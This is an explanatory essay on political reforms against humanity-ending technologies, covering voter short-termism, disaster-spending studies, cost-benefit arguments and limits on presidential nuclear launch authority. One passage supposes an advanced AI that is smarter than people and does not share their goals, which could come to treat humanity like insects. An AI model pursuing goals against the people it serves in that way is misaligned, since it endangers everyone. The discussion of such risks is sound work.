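# Political safeguards against humanity-ending technologies: reforms to elected officials, parties and voters

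## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A political safeguard is a rule or body within politics meant to reduce the chance of a catastrophic decision or a failure to prevent catastrophe. The philosopher Ioannis Votsis has argued that adding such safeguards is the best defence against technologies that could end humanity, and that they belong at three levels: elected officials, political parties and voters. Writers on the subject most often have in mind nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

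The proposal focuses on politics because governments make so many of the relevant decisions. They control the nuclear arsenals, pay for much of the world's defence against pandemics, and write the laws that bind laboratories and technology companies. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill put combined government spending at more than $25 trillion a year and call governments the best means available for solving large-scale coordination problems. But they also report that elected officials usually work on time horizons of two to five years, and that official estimates of a law's cost typically stop within a decade. This tendency is called political short-termism, which means giving later effects less weight in public decisions than their size and probability warrant.

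John and MacAskill propose public bodies that would make legislatures take the distant future into account. They are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. But people don't need to be longtermists to worry about humanity-ending technologies. A voter who cares only about her own children has reason enough to fear a war or an epidemic that would kill everyone now alive.

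### Existential risk and humanity-ending technology

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Examples include asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, and a worldwide tyranny from which people could never free themselves, even if most of them survived it. A humanity-ending technology is one whose use, misuse or failure could kill everyone. This term is narrower because it excludes natural causes and permanent oppression. It covers both existing and future inventions. In *How civilization could destroy itself*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) calls a future technological breakthrough that could destroy everyone a "black ball", and he thinks humanity is on its way to making one.

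Scholars disagree about how to define the broader term. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), defines existential risks by the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. J. Joseph Porter and Adam Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, borrow instead from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people have a fundamental interest in two capacities, a sense of justice and the ability to form a conception of the good. On their account a catastrophe is existential if it permanently destroys humanity's ability to develop and exercise the two. (Porter and Gibbons, themselves philosophers, go on to argue that existential risk gives some reason to doubt that justice requires democracy.)

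In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to the dominant approach in existential risk studies, which measures an existential catastrophe by how much value is lost. They argue that this approach rests on longtermism, utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being) and transhumanism (the hope that technology will carry people beyond their present nature). Most people do not share these values, yet researchers in the field often speak of humanity as a whole.

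Their objection has less force against the narrower concept of humanity-ending technology. Ethical views differ on whether a civilisation that survives but stagnates has suffered a catastrophe, but almost all of them count killing everyone alive as bad. Changing how a democracy works requires agreement among people with many different values, so the narrower concept is a better starting point.

Andrew Leigh, an Australian member of parliament, wants to reform democracy partly to reduce such dangers. In a Lowy Institute article about his book *What's the Worst That Could Happen?*, he outlines how each technology could cause harm. Nuclear missiles on hair-trigger alert might turn a miscalculation into a large-scale war. The explosions would not reach everyone, so extinction would have to result from the aftermath, when smoke from burning cities could dim the sunlight and cause harvests to fail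 across the world. Terrorists might genetically engineer a disease that spreads as quickly as measles and is far more deadly.

The danger from AI is a machine that is smarter than people and does not share their goals. Leigh fears it would regard humanity much as most people regard insects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on this problem since 2001, describes the task in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* as shaping a powerful artificial mind's preferences and behavior so that it does not kill everyone. For nuclear war and disease, the most doubtful step is from killing very many people to killing everyone, including people on remote islands and those with natural resistance to the pathogen.

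In 2020, Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6. This is one author's judgement, since humanity has never gone extinct and there is no record from which to calculate a frequency. The figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including natural ones and permanent oppression, not just those caused by technology. Leigh quotes it as the chance of a "species-ending event", which is slightly stronger than what Ord estimated. Natural dangers probably add little to the total. For example, Porter and Gibbons cite Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000,000,000 for a catastrophic stellar explosion in the same period.

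Leigh compares Ord's one-in-six estimate to playing Russian roulette once a century and asks what would happen over another thousand years. If the chance of surviving each century is 5/6, the chance of surviving ten in a row is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 0.16, which leaves roughly a five in six chance that humanity never reaches the year 3000. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant. The risk would fall if people learned to control the technologies and rise if they invented more of them. Even if Ord's estimate is ten times too high, the risk is still 1 in 60 per century, so the case for doing something does not depend on the exact figure.

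### Votsis's argument

Ioannis Votsis made his case in *Will Tomorrow be Another Day?*, a talk at an independently organised TEDx event. His list of *Talks* dates it to June 2017 and names SouthBank International London as the host. He was then at New College of the Humanities and the London School of Economics, and is now professor of philosophy at Northeastern University London, according to the university's profile *Ioannis Votsis*. He works mostly in the philosophy of science and of AI.

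1. Humanity faces clear existential threats, and perhaps the greatest of them come from its own invention of humanity-ending technologies.
2. The best way to tackle these threats is to add safeguards to the political process.
3. The political process has three levels (elected officials, political parties and voters), and all three need changes.
4. Critics will object that such changes are radical, and that people should not try to fix what is not broken.
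5. Some changes must nevertheless come before it is too late, because the outcome at stake is the end of humanity.

In the published abstract, Votsis names the three levels but not the specific changes he wants at each. In May 2019 he gave a separate talk, "Informed Voting", in which he compared his own voting system with John Stuart Mill's plural voting, which gives some citizens more votes than others. The later talk is not evidence of what he proposed in 2017.

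The proposal depends heavily on the second step, which the abstract asserts without argument. Leigh lists direct measures against each danger: better security for DNA synthesis, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, a universal principle of no first use of nuclear weapons, and programming principles that would make advanced computers observant, humble and altruistic. A sceptic could say that reformers should put their effort into these measures rather than into changing the political system.

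A defender of Votsis can reply that such measures need a law, a budget or a treaty, and that a political system that neglects the danger will neglect these measures too. Leigh reasons similarly. He expects that an international agreement on AI safety will be impossible if populists are in charge, so he wants to change the politics as well as the policies. The same idea appears in CyberScoop's *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* (2023), a keynote speech to a security conference in San Francisco. It argues that mid-18th-century systems of governance are poorly suited to the 21st century and that technologies with catastrophic risks call for new ones.

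This reply shows that politics matters, but not that rebuilding political institutions would achieve more than campaigning for the direct measures through existing ones. A reader could accept the first claim, reject the second, and lobby for safer DNA synthesis.

The fifth step draws on the fact that humanity could recover and learn from a lesser disaster but not from an existential catastrophe, so all prevention has to come beforehand. Porter and Gibbons also stress this, and add that nobody can wait to see which political system dealt best with such a catastrophe. Researchers can only study how far a system promotes informed, rational and long-term decisions in general, and infer from this how it would cope. Evidence for any particular safeguard is therefore bound to be indirect.

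The conclusion is also more modest than the proposal, since "some changes" could mean a single new rule for officials, while Votsis asks for changes at every level. The best support for this larger demand is that the levels depend on one another.

### How voters, parties and officials depend on one another

In an electoral democracy, voters choose among candidates, most of whom a party has already selected. The winners then make decisions about dangerous technologies themselves or delegate them to regulators, public health agencies and military commanders. Influence also runs in the opposite direction, because officials try to anticipate what voters will reward and parties pick candidates they expect to win. China and North Korea have nuclear weapons but no competitive national elections, so safeguards applied to voters, parties or officials can affect their decisions only indirectly, through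 diplomacy. Private companies build most of the advanced AI, and these safeguards can affect their decisions only indirectly too, through law.

Funding for pandemic prevention shows how a failure at one level can undo good work at the others. Suppose a country is considering a permanent programme with laboratories to detect new diseases, stocks of protective equipment and inspections of firms that make DNA to order. The programme costs money every year, and when it works, nothing visible happens.

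If officials and parties favour the programme but voters do not notice it, a rival can promise to spend the money on a tax cut, win the election and close the laboratories. If voters care, but every large party chooses its candidates for loyalty or fundraising skill and leaves pandemics out of its platform, voters have nobody to vote for on the issue. If voters care and the winning party has promised the money, a minister who faces an election in two years can still move it to reducing hospital waiting lists, where the results will show before the vote.

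A broken promise of that kind also affects how people vote later. John and MacAskill point out that people who cannot trust governments to keep their commitments will oppose policies meant to benefit the future, since a later government may abandon the policy or divert the investment. For example, a citizen who has seen one prevention fund disappear has a sensible reason to vote against the next.

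Officials' good intentions may not be enough either. Leigh joined anti-nuclear rallies as a teenager, yet he writes that when he entered parliament in 2010, existential risk "didn't loom large" for him. His priority was people's quality of life.

The example supports part of Votsis's claim. A reform at one level can fail because of what happens at another, so a reformer has to consider all three. That does not mean all three need new rules. One level may already work well enough in a given country, or a strong safeguard at one level may make up for weakness at another. For example, a law that fixed the prevention budget for ten years would protect it from a minister's temptations and, for a while, from voters' indifference.

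Accounts of the COVID-19 pandemic differ over which part of the political system failed. Porter and Gibbons cite democracies' ineffective response as an example of the harm done by voter ignorance, which leads people to support candidates with bad policies and gives legislators a reason to go along with them. Leigh blames populism, a style of politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. He thinks populists' disdain for experts and institutions made the pandemic much worse.

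John and MacAskill suggest, more tentatively, that decision-makers may have assumed the new virus would resemble SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, instead of forecasting from the properties of the virus itself, such as how many people each case infects and what share of cases die. All of these explanations could apply to the same country at once. Porter and Gibbons also think that most existing non-democracies, as well as most democracies, would have been terribly underprepared for a much deadlier virus, which makes it hard to blame elections alone.

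## Why elections give weak reasons to prevent catastrophe

Elections reward officials for results that voters can see before the next vote, but voters cannot see a catastrophe that was prevented. John and MacAskill trace political short-termism to what political actors know, what they want and what their institutions reward. A well-informed minister may not care enough to act, and one who does care may work in a system that penalises action.

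### Knowledge, motives and institutions

The benefits of prevention depend on several uncertain conditions, whose probabilities multiply. Suppose a health minister can pay either for hospital wards that will certainly save 200 lives, or for a vaccine stockpile that would save 10,000 lives in a pandemic. The stockpile helps only if the pandemic comes (a 10% chance), the vaccine works (40%) and later governments maintain the stock (40%). The chance of all three is 1.6%, so the stockpile would save 160 lives on average, and the minister sensibly chooses the wards. If new trials raised the chance that the vaccine works to 80%, the average would rise to 320 lives and the stockpile would be the better choice.

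John and MacAskill call this kind of discounting rational and think that better information about the future would reduce it. They also say that people err by reacting more strongly to a vivid danger than to an abstract trend, and by overestimating their ability to control risks.

Even someone who knows all the probabilities may value a benefit less merely because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference. At a rate of 3% a year, a death a century from now counts about one nineteenth as much as a death today. According to John and MacAskill, scholars broadly agree that political actors are impatient in this way, but not on how impatient they are. Political actors also favour their own families, friends and communities, none of whom live in the distant future.

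These motives explain neglect of the far future better than neglect of a war or epidemic that could come this decade. At the same 3% discount rate, a death ten years from now counts about three quarters as much as a death today, and the dead would include the decision-maker's own relatives.

Institutions can stop officials from acting even when they have the knowledge and motive to do so. Suppose a legislature's budget office counts only ten years of costs and benefits, and a safety programme costs $1 billion a year over that period but prevents $50 billion of damage in the decades that follow. The official estimate will show a cost of $10 billion and no benefit. Elections create a similar problem over an even shorter period, since politicians want visible benefits they can soon take credit for and costs that arrive later. John and MacAskill add that politicians depend on firms with short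 horizons, that the 24-hour news cycle forces them to react almost instantly, and that legislatures pass huge combined bills before anyone can discuss them properly.

### A programme that works and wins no votes

Suppose a hypothetical technology has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and a country of 50 million people can halve that risk with a programme that costs $2 billion a year. Over a four-year term, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.999⁴, or about 0.4%, without the programme and 1 − 0.9995⁴, or about 0.2%, with it. The reduction of 0.2 percentage points would save about 100,000 of the country's citizens in expectation, at $80,000 per life.

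In more than 99% of terms, no catastrophe happens whether or not the programme exists, so voters see a bill of $8 billion, or $160 per person, but no benefit. A rival who cancels the programme will almost certainly preside over four years without a catastrophe and can then point to them as proof that the money was wasted.

The programme makes the difference between survival and extinction in about one term in 500. If it succeeds in such a term, nobody can tell, because nobody sees the disaster it prevented. If the government has cancelled it, no voters survive to punish the official responsible. So at every election that takes place, the official who cancelled the programme has no disaster on their record.

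Unlike extinction, smaller disasters leave survivors who can vote. A government that neglects flood defences risks losing office after a flood, so it has some reason to build them. Many measures against humanity-ending technologies also protect against smaller disasters. For example, a laboratory network that could detect an engineered plague would also detect ordinary influenza, and voters might reward a government for that. The electoral incentive is weakest for measures that are useful only against extinction.

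Most of the benefit also goes to people who cannot vote in the country that pays for the programme. That country's 50 million citizens make up less than 1% of the world's population, so more than 99% of the living people the programme protects are foreigners. People not yet born cannot vote anywhere. Each government has a reason to wait for another to pay.

Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the same problem arises among individuals. Many people would gain from a safer world, but anyone who works for it bears a large part of the burden and receives only a small part of the benefit. They add that politicians and regulators have little incentive to act, since few voters know about the risks.

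### Rational ignorance

Voters' lack of knowledge may itself be a reasonable choice. Rational ignorance means staying uninformed because one vote is too unlikely to matter to repay the cost of learning. For a self-interested voter, learning pays only if

p × B > C,

where p is the chance that her vote decides the election, B is what she gains if the better side wins, and C is the cost of finding out which side is better.

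Suppose a programme to prevent a catastrophe is worth $10,000 to a voter, and her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding whether it continues. Her expected gain from voting correctly is a tenth of a cent. If she needs ten hours to understand the issue and values her time at $20 an hour, learning costs her $200, far more than she can expect to gain, even though the issue is a threat to her life. She would do better to spend those hours comparing cars, because she alone decides which car she buys.

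If she instead values each of her 50 million fellow citizens' interests as much as her own, B rises to $500 billion and the expected gain from a correct vote rises to $50,000. Even if studying the issue has only a 1 in 100 chance of correcting her vote, it is worth $500 to her, more than the $200 it costs. Rational ignorance therefore explains well how self-interested voters behave, but it does not show that a public-spirited voter should stay uninformed. Voters can also save time by following the advice of people or organisations they trust, although this works only if someone they trust has studied the danger.

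### How American voters treated disaster spending

The best evidence on how elections affect catastrophe prevention comes from disasters smaller than human extinction. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the economist Andrew Healy and the political economist Neil Malhotra examined federal spending on natural disasters in the United States. They used results from more than 3,000 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For the three years before each election, they measured spending on relief, such as compensation for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control and planning for hurricanes.

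They then estimated how each type of spending affected the vote share of the president's party, controlling for disaster damage, the party's previous result in the county, lasting differences between counties and national conditions in each election year. They measured spending as the natural logarithm of one plus dollars per person, so each extra dollar matters less as the total grows.

Voters rewarded relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, and Healy and Malhotra calculate that roughly $27,000 of relief gained one additional vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Its estimated effect was slightly negative, and the difference between the effects of the two kinds of spending was statistically significant.

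Federal spending followed a similar pattern. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

To find out whether this was a mistake, Healy and Malhotra compared preparedness spending with damage in later years. A 1% increase in spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million, while the additional preparedness cost about $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in one cycle. After allowing for benefits in later cycles, a 4% interest rate and the gradual wearing out of the investment, they estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness was worth about $15 in total.

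That return is an average over the projects the government funded. If it funded the most urgent ones first, the next dollar would achieve less. Even so, the return could fall a long way before additional preparedness stopped being worthwhile.

Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour:

- **Timing of the credit:** Voters might fail to reward a president for projects that finish under a successor. But they gave no more credit for projects that began and ended within a single term.
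- **Short memories:** Voters might notice only recent spending. But spending in the year before the election had about the same effect as spending over three years.
- **Size:** Voters might overlook small projects. But larger amounts of preparedness spending earned no reward either.
- **Who receives the money:** Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief that took the form of shared benefits such as clearing debris.

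The last result suggests that people vote for a government that sends them money. This is bad news for measures against humanity-ending technologies, which mostly protect everyone at once and pay nobody directly. The result doesn't show whether voters would reward preparedness spending if they received it directly, because only 0.4% of it went to individuals.

A frightening event can change voters' priorities for a while. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64% of California's voters approved a plan to borrow money for flood control, although experts had warned about the state's levees before the hurricane. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. Part of that drop may reflect the narrower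 question, but Healy and Malhotra think the concern itself had faded. They also say that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government invested heavily, and perhaps too heavily, in airport security to prevent a danger that voters could easily picture.

The study is limited evidence about what voters want, because voters may value preparedness but not know how much of it their county has received, or be unable to tell whether it works. More recent survey evidence supports this more favourable view of voters. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes research in which majorities of Americans, across parties and levels of education and trust in government, favoured disaster prevention even when it involved trade-offs. Respondents allotted 48% to preparedness, far more than the United States now spends.

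The two findings are compatible because survey respondents consider prevention directly, whereas voters in an election judge a president on everything at once. If voters already want prevention, reformers need to make officials' work on it visible enough to affect votes, but they do not need to change voters' values.

Doubt about the future may explain part of the remaining resistance. *Why do citizens discount the future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) describes a public opinion experiment in which people gave significantly less weight to delayed policy benefits, and much of this bias came from uncertainty about the long term. Governments might therefore win more support for long-term policies by making their promises more credible.

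### How elected politicians decide

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave the same decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to members of the public. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors of judgement, which suggests that uninformed voters can't safely rely on the people they elect to make better decisions than they would.

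One task in the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* concerned a $500 million government loan scheme that had returned less than its managers promised. The managers wanted another $100 million to recover the rest, and 84% of politicians voted to extend the scheme, compared with 71% of citizens. The researchers treat this as a test of sunk-cost bias, the tendency to keep investing in a project because of money already spent. Politicians also favored whichever policy was described as the status quo more than citizens did.

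Another task asked people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble in response to a disease. When the researchers described the options as gains, 41% of politicians took the gamble, compared with 80% when they described equivalent options as losses. Citizens shifted by a similar amount, from 36% to 71%. A minister's decision about a risky safety measure could therefore depend on how an adviser words the briefing.

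The results on patience are less discouraging. The researchers asked how large a return would persuade people to wait two years for it. The average was 14.31 for politicians and 14.63 for citizens, a difference that could be chance. Mentioning an election raised the politicians' average only slightly, which could also be chance. On this measure, politicians were on average no more impatient than citizens, although Sheffer and colleagues describe the two groups' time preferences as distinct. The samples were also uneven. Members of Canada's New Democratic Party, for example, made up 59% of the Canadian politicians in the second round of interviews but held only 33% of the seats.

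Later surveys of Canadian local politicians give more direct evidence about long-term policy. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) asked more than 1,500 of them what to do about a crumbling bridge. They could choose quick repairs that would last ten years, or a new bridge that would last at least sixty but take five years to build and disrupt traffic throughout. A majority chose the new bridge in each of the three annual surveys, although support fell by about 12 percentage points when the researchers described the disruption as more severe.

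Politicians were no more likely to choose quick repairs over a new bridge when their own next election was close. But those who thought voters focus on the short term were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters focus on the long term. This suggests that some officials may neglect the future because they underestimate the public, although politicians who prefer quick repairs for other reasons may assume that voters agree with them.

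The survey is a weak test of how officials would treat a humanity-ending technology, because politicians risk nothing in a hypothetical vote, Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, and everyone can see a new bridge, unlike a catastrophe that was prevented. But the survey is still evidence against the idea that elections make all politicians short-sighted.

Sheffer and colleagues cite the political scientist Alan Jacobs, who argued in 2011 that theories of extreme short-termism cannot easily explain why governments sometimes make long-term investments that impose immediate burdens on voters. Governments in different countries and periods have made different choices, which Jacobs attributes to differences in electoral conditions, institutions and ways of thinking. His argument gives reformers some encouragement, because if short-termism varies with institutions, better institutions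 might weaken it.

### The case that counts only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophe even by the standards they apply to the safety of living citizens, so future people's lack of a vote cannot be the only reason prevention is weak. They use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's cost with the monetary value of its effects. US agencies already use it for major regulations.

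They begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which would be at least five ninths of the population if the world has fewer than 9 billion people. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

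Next they propose measures including better protective equipment, vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and AI safety research. They expect the full set to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

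The calculation then runs as follows:

1. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe reduces each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. The lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses for the value of saving a life is about $7 million, which makes the total benefit $1.27 trillion.
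4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so their share is about $517 billion.

The measures therefore pass the test even if benefits to foreigners and future generations are excluded. Shulman and Thornley regard these assumptions as cautious. They consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of the reduction in risk. With that estimate, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits to Americans would be more than twenty times the costs. The invented programme described earlier would also pass easily, since its cost of $80,000 per life is far below the $7 million figure.

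The weakest input is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, because nobody has measured how much these measures would reduce it. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure as modest because the measures would have to prevent a catastrophe in just one of a thousand possible worlds consistent with present evidence. The benefits to living Americans would cover the full $400 billion if the measures reduced the risk by about 0.08 percentage points, which is only about 4% of the risk they estimate for the decade. If the true risk were ten times lower, the measures would have to remove about 42% of it, which is much harder to believe.

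The case for preventing pandemics depends less on such guesses because it is based on a disaster that people have already lived through. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, reducing the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost.

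If this argument is right, the main fault is that governments fail their current voters, not that they neglect future people. They fail current voters because those voters do not see the danger, cannot observe successful prevention and gain little as individuals from demanding it. Giving future people a perfect representative in the legislature would solve none of these problems. Neglect of foreigners may matter more than neglect of future people, especially in small countries. With the same value for each life, a country of 5 million people would receive only about $8 billion of benefit from the $400 billion of measures, so it would have no reason to pay for them on its own.

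Shulman and Thornley think that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that treated the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming moral disaster. The main exception is refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save few people now alive, so a government would need another reason to build them. Shulman and Thornley propose persuading citizens to pay for them out of concern for future people. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year each, the government would be justified in spending $1.65 billion a year.

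## Choosing and restraining the people who hold office

Poor electoral incentives affect every politician, but a few hold so much power that one person's judgement could decide whether a catastrophe happens. The clearest case is the US president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. Reformers have suggested limiting what such leaders can do alone, keeping dangerous people out of office, and changing how long officials serve.

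### Who must agree to a nuclear launch

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, the president can ask military advisers for their opinion before ordering the use of nuclear weapons, but the advisers must then transmit and carry out the order. The 2020 edition adds that the president does not need the agreement of the advisers or Congress.

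To order a nuclear strike, the president uses a case of communications equipment called the football and proves his identity with codes from a card called the biscuit. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*, officers must refuse an unlawful order, but no senior officer has a formal veto. Even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, can only advise. In April 2026 a former CIA analyst claimed that the chairman had stopped President Trump from using the codes. The White House called the claim false, and nobody has confirmed it.

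If warning systems detect an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and other advisers, but a president who wants to strike first does not have to consult anyone. *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons*, a 2026 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, compares this with the war that the United States began against Iran that year. The war required advance planning by many civilian and military officials, whereas a nuclear launch could take only minutes.

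The rule dates from 1948, when the National Security Council left the decision to the president. It was partly a safeguard because it helped to prevent commanders from launching weapons without authorisation, as Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*. Reformers now worry more that a president will authorise an unwise first strike.

### What a second person's consent would change

Requiring a second person's consent would help only if that person judged independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a president orders an unjustified strike. An official who would refuse four out of five such orders reduces the chance of a launch to 0.2%, but a loyal appointee who would refuse only one in five reduces it to 0.8%. The defence secretary is therefore a doubtful choice, because presidents choose their secretaries and can dismiss them.

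Congress is more independent but slower, and a public debate would warn the enemy. The Los Angeles Times article proposes a compromise in which a president would have to consult congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons first, except in a war Congress had already declared or to defeat an imminent nuclear attack. This is weaker than requiring their consent, since the president could launch over their objections.

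Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu want a stricter rule. The U.S. Senate bill, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would bar the government from spending federal money on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. A strike would count as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had first confirmed to the president a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies.

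This condition is hard to meet. Congress has not declared war since 1942, and US forces fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without a declaration. Congress has often passed resolutions authorising military force instead, but these would not be enough.

Markey and Lieu have introduced versions of the bill several times since 2017, most recently in January 2025. By early 2026 the latest version had 7 co-sponsors in the Senate and 26 in the House but had received no hearings, according to the Common Dreams opinion article *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*. As of May 2026, WTFVote's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) listed no action on the House version after its referral to two committees. Markey also drafted the restriction as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. Senate, 2025), but presidents still had sole authority in June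 2026.

The war with Iran has since increased the pressure on Congress. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*, reported on 1 November that more than 200 organisations wanted Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran. But Congress had adjourned at the end of September until after the midterm elections, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, and the Senate had failed to pass a resolution challenging Trump's war powers in Iran. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

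### Deterrence and enforcement

Opponents of such limits argue that the present system lets a president decide quickly in a crisis. Nuclear deterrence depends on enemies believing that the United States would retaliate, and Dumbacher writes that it depends on the military retaliating as soon as the president gives a legal order. An enemy might be more willing to attack if it thought the president would have to wait for Congress to vote while missiles were on their way.

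The bill largely avoids this problem because it lets the president retaliate once the two officials have confirmed a nuclear strike. It does not specify whether missiles still in flight count as a strike. If they do not, the president would have to wait for the first explosion. The country could lose some of its land-based missiles as a result, but waiting would also prevent a launch in response to a false alarm. The Los Angeles Times proposal's exception for imminent attacks would let the president act sooner, but a president could also invoke it by mistake or dishonestly.

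The part of the objection that concerns allies is harder to answer. The United States has kept the option of using nuclear weapons first partly to deter conventional, chemical or biological attacks on its allies, and the bill would weaken that threat. Its supporters can reply that few enemies would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a conventional one. But they have to accept some loss of deterrence in exchange for a lower chance that one person starts a nuclear war.

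It is also unclear whether Congress has the power to impose the limit. The Congressional Research Service treats sole authority as part of the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* attributes it largely to policy tradition, which would be easier to change. Courts may never settle the question. *Can Congress Limit the President's Power to Launch Nuclear Weapons?* (2017), a library's summary of a legal analysis for Congress, notes that judges have often dismissed war powers disputes between Congress and the president on jurisdictional grounds.

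A president might ignore the law. War on the Rocks points out that Congress can't legally enforce its requirements on a disobedient executive, and has to rely on funding, oversight and impeachment. These would all come too late to stop a launch. Sirota, in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, notes that the bill relies on Congress's power over spending, and says it also seems designed to let military leaders refuse a first strike if they see no proof that Congress has authorised it. At present, an officer who doubts such an order has to decide alone, within minutes, whether it is lawful. Under the bill, the officer could instead check for proof of authorisation, which is a much simpler test.

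### Screening the people in charge

Limits on launch authority apply to every president, so nobody has to judge a particular president's character. Screening requires judging individuals. The US military's Personnel Reliability Program already screens staff who handle nuclear weapons, checking their health, psychological stability and past conduct before they begin nuclear duty. Supervisors continue to monitor them, and commanders can remove anyone they consider unreliable.

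Presidents go through no such process. They gain control of the arsenal by winning an election and do not need a security clearance. The 25th Amendment to the US Constitution allows the vice president and a majority of the cabinet to take power from a president who cannot do the job. If the president objects, Congress has 21 days to decide, and two thirds of each chamber must agree to keep the president out of power. This procedure can deal with a stroke or dementia, but it relies on people the president chose, and it does not stop a healthy but cruel candidate from taking office.

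Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, propose screening candidates for malevolent traits, focusing on four that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance combined with a need for admiration. Psychopathy involves boldness, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy or guilt, and sadism is taking pleasure in other people's suffering.

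Many people have these traits to a slight degree, but Althaus and Baumann are concerned with the few who have at least some of them to a very high degree, and cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples. They expect such leaders to take more risks, make more threats and be less willing to bargain peacefully, which could make nuclear war more likely. They want to select against the traits instead of treating them because the traits appear fairly stable over a lifetime and have no established treatment.

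Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that there is limited evidence that the traits cause catastrophes. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extremist ideology may explain the same atrocities. Some evidence from democracies does link leaders' character to war. Althaus and Baumann cite Gallagher and Allen (2014), which found that US presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force.

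### Which tests, and for whom

Most existing tests of these traits are interviews or questionnaires, which an intelligent candidate can beat by lying. Studies of psychopathy also rely heavily on people who were caught and imprisoned. One common measure, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, has 20 items in two groups. The first covers traits such as cruelty and manipulativeness, and the second covers traits such as impulsiveness and unrealistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people probably score high on the first group and low on the second, because self-control helps them hide what they are like.

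Several tests of candidates might be harder to fake. Former colleagues could rate a candidate, although a charming or powerful candidate might have fooled, bribed or frightened them. Investigators could look into a candidate's past as they do for a top-secret security clearance, when they interview former spouses, friends and neighbours, review medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes give a lie-detector test.

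No reliable brain-scan test for malevolence exists yet, but scans might one day detect pleasure, or a lack of distress, when a person sees others in pain. To build such a test, researchers would need scans from people already known to be malevolent, most of whom would have a diagnosis. The test might then miss the self-controlled people who worry Althaus and Baumann most.

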